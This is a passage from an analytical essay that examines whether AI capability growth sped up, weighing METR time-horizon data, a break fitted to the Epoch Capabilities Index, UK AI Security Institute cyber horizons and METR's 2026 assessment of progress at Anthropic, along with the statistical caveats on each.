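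METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May 2026, with the warning about measurements above 16 hours, and its update log in September listed nothing later. GPT-5.6 Sol, evaluated in June, has no robust value. In November, the chart of METR's data on Globaia, a website that tracks AI trends, still ended in April. The series therefore omits the models that followed, including those most relevant to whether the faster pace lasted.

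Refitting with models up to April 2026 changes the estimates little. Poleg lists METR's doubling times as about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023, compared with 196 and 131 in January. The new models lowered the estimates, while the corrected curve fit raised them.

### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Now that time-horizon measurements are at their ceiling, a measure that keeps adding harder benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is more useful. Epoch AI found that frontier ECI scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

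Epoch AI normally leaves out models from before 2023 and models with fewer than four benchmark results. To get a longer baseline for this analysis, it went back to December 2021 and accepted early models with only three results, although every record-setter had at least four. That gave 149 models, of which 17 set a record on release. Epoch AI then fitted two joined lines to those 17, trying 5,000 break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the time range. The best-fitting break date was 8 April 2024.

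| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The joined lines have a BIC of 47.0 and the single line 50.4, which Epoch AI converts to a Bayes factor of 5.7 for a break. The break had the better BIC in about 80% of 2,000 resampled data sets. Neither figure corrects for the search for the best break date. The published AIC scores imply an $F$ of about 10 for the best date, compared with 21.9 for the fourteen time horizons. Andrews's 5% threshold for a search this wide is between 8.7 and 9.7, and a series of 17 points needs a somewhat higher one. The ECI break is therefore borderline.

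The early scores in this series are also very uncertain. GPT-4 scored 125.8, with a 95% interval from 114.6 to 132.7. That interval spans more than two years of progress at the rate before the break. Only six record-setting models come before the break, and the three from before March 2022 have even wider intervals. Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023, though it found that leaving them out did not substantially change its conclusions. Its original analysis did not compare the break with a smooth acceleration, but its later comparison of eight curves did.

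Later scores also test the ECI break. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at 150 points, so refits do not move it. Globaia shows the frontier at 174 in November 2026, fifteen months after GPT-5, set by Claude Fable 5.2. Extending the slope from before the break gives about 160 for that date, and extending the slope after it gives about 169. Eleven of the fifteen months came after the data in Epoch AI's fit. The final step to 174 was unusually large and may be a one-off, but the total gain is too big for a return to 8 points a year.

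### A separate series for cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimates time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. It first estimated that these horizons double every eight months and later revised the figure to 4.7 months. The revision raises the estimated slope from 1.5 to 2.55 doublings a year, a 70% increase similar to the change proposed for METR's series.

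The revision is a refit, so it shares the weakness of METR's refits. The two later models are better evidence because they lie above both the eight-month and the 4.7-month doubling trends, but two points are too few to tell whether the slope rose again or the level jumped once.

### How far the series corroborate one another

Three series that speed up at roughly the same time look much more convincing than one. How much more depends on whether their errors are independent. If two estimates of a change in slope are equally precise and their errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging them multiplies the standard error by

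$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

Averaging two equally precise estimates cuts the standard error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 13% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Similarly, multiplying the ECI's Bayes factor of 5.7 by the factor of about 16 found for the time horizons would give about 91, but that is valid only if the two series' errors are independent.

The time-horizon and ECI series overlap considerably, but they are not identical. Of the nine models that set time-horizon records from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, five also set an ECI record in Epoch AI's data: GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, o3 and GPT-5. If OpenAI was unusually strong in that period for reasons that will not recur, that would have raised both series. The other four models, all from Anthropic, set no ECI record. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9 on the ECI, level with GPT-5, but its TH1 horizon is twice as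 long as GPT-5's.

Epoch AI found an acceleration of 40% in METR's series in October 2024, whereas the fourteen-model fit has one of 83% five months earlier. Epoch AI's table of METR's data probably explains part of the difference. It gives GPT-4o the date of a November 2024 version and GPT-3.5 the date of a September 2023 version. Better models had come out by those dates, so neither sets a record. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 lie furthest below the long-run line, and without them the early series is straighter and the bend gentler.

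A forum critic has gone further and argued that a single flaw in measurement could have produced both 2024 breaks. The argument turns on discrimination, the steepness with which success rises with ability. On a steep test, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score. For the ECI, it runs as follows:

1. Around the time that reasoning models appeared, researchers released many new benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning.
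2. These benchmarks discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as those from before 2024.
3. They also test what reasoning models do best, so the ability that the index measures shifted towards the strengths of the newest models.
4. Steady progress would then look faster from 2024 on.

METR's suite has a similar boundary between single-action tasks and longer ones. A long task is roughly a chain of short actions that must all succeed. If each action succeeds with probability $p$, a chain of $n$ succeeds with probability $p^n$, so a small gain in $p$ produces a large gain on long tasks. With ten actions, raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the success rate from 35% to 60%. The critic places the boundary at an overall score of about 25% and sees METR's scores start to grow faster near the same point.

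Some other results fit this explanation, though the critic calls the case for it far from conclusive. WeirdML, the only measure in Epoch AI's comparison that did not accelerate, is a single benchmark with low discrimination. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 discriminates 30–40% less sharply than its successors.

The seam at 25% comes too early to explain the change in METR's series. In Epoch AI's table, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 already has an average score of 36%, and GPT-4o has 41%. The score rose by about 4 points a year between those two models, then by about 22 points a year from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 75%. Uneven discrimination among the longer tasks, where both increases occurred, might still explain the difference.

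The argument about the ECI is harder to dismiss. The index estimates each benchmark's steepness and corrects for it, so steeper benchmarks alone would not distort the results. However, this correction assumes that scores on all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, and it does not account for a shift in which skills the benchmarks test. Recomputing the index from benchmarks released before 2024 would remove the shift, but recent models score close to the maximum on many of those benchmarks, which makes the models hard to tell apart. The ECI therefore provides some corroboration, but less than its separate name and method suggest.

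Laboratories concentrate their training on programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may be weaker in other areas. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmarks with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Four months is a short period, and the data cover messy work inside a company, whereas the benchmark uses self-contained tasks. The data do not show whether METR's doubling time changed in 2024, but they are a reason not to treat it as the growth rate of AI capability in general.

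### A later change of slope at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of the pace of progress inside Anthropic, based on internal data and staff interviews gathered between 12 August and 29 October. It concerns a second change of slope, about 18 months after the one in 2024. METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI (AECI) and included unreleased Anthropic models.

According to Globaia, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one as 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times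 as fast.

The earlier slope of 15 points a year matches the pace that Epoch AI found for the whole frontier after April 2024, so METR is comparing the latest year with a period that was already fast compared with 2022 and 2023. Growth at Anthropic has since sped up, whereas it should have fallen back towards 8 points a year by now if the 2024 speed-up had been temporary.

The factor of 1.9 depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Adding other laboratories' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR sees two possible reasons for this, according to Globaia. Anthropic may have trailed the frontier in 2025 and then caught up, which would make 1.4 closer to the truth, or other laboratories may have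 tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. The public frontier gained 24 points in fifteen months, or about 19 a year. That is 1.25 times Epoch AI's earlier slope, which is more consistent with the lower figure.

A single jump could also have raised the slope from 15 points a year to 29. By the earlier formula for a line fitted across a jump, a step of about 9 points halfway through the year would be enough. A step that size equals seven and a half months of progress at the earlier rate. Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, almost exactly halfway through the year that METR measured.

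In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that a step at Mythos with no change of rate is a defensible reading of the public models alone, but he argues that the internal models rule it out. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. By October, a step followed by the old rate would differ by about 7 points from a lasting rate of 29 points a year. That gap is the width of Epoch AI's 95% interval for a single leading model such as Gemini 3 Pro, so three models can favour one account but hardly settle the question. Globaia reports that other commentators think a one-time jump fits the data equally well.

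Infobae summarises METR's own cautions. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio measured against it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot refit the series or check how sensitive the break is to its date.
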